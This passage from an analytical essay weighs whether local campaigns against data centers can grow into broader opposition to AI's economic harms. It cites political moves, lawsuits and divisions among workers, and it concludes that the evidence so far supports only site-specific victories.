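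The other reading is that local campaigns can be a first step toward opposing the wider harm. Residents who have fought one data center know each other, have dealt with a lawyer and have learned which officials will listen. Such groups can take up new grievances, as the No Kings protesters did when the United States went to war with Iran. Sanders moved from a report on jobs to a bill on data centers, which shows that politicians already connect the two issues. If enough towns refused to host data centers, computing power would become more expensive, and employers would have less reason to replace people with AI. The protests and the Public Citizen lawsuit address the wider harm more directly, because a halt to development would affect every employer and ministry that planned to use the next models.

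A campaign that expands could lose allies, however. A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about her job can oppose the same data center for different reasons, and the farmer may drop his opposition once the developer agrees to use less water. Workers are divided as well. Fortune notes that data centers badly need electricians, who therefore have good reason to want more data centers. Jedlička predicted a similar division on a larger scale, between people who profit from AI and people who lose by it, though the polls have so far found that worry about AI crosses party lines.

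The first reading has more evidence, since the victories so far have been over particular sites and contracts. The second is a prediction about what these groups will do next. It would be much more convincing if a group formed to stop a data center went on to challenge the software in its county's benefits office.
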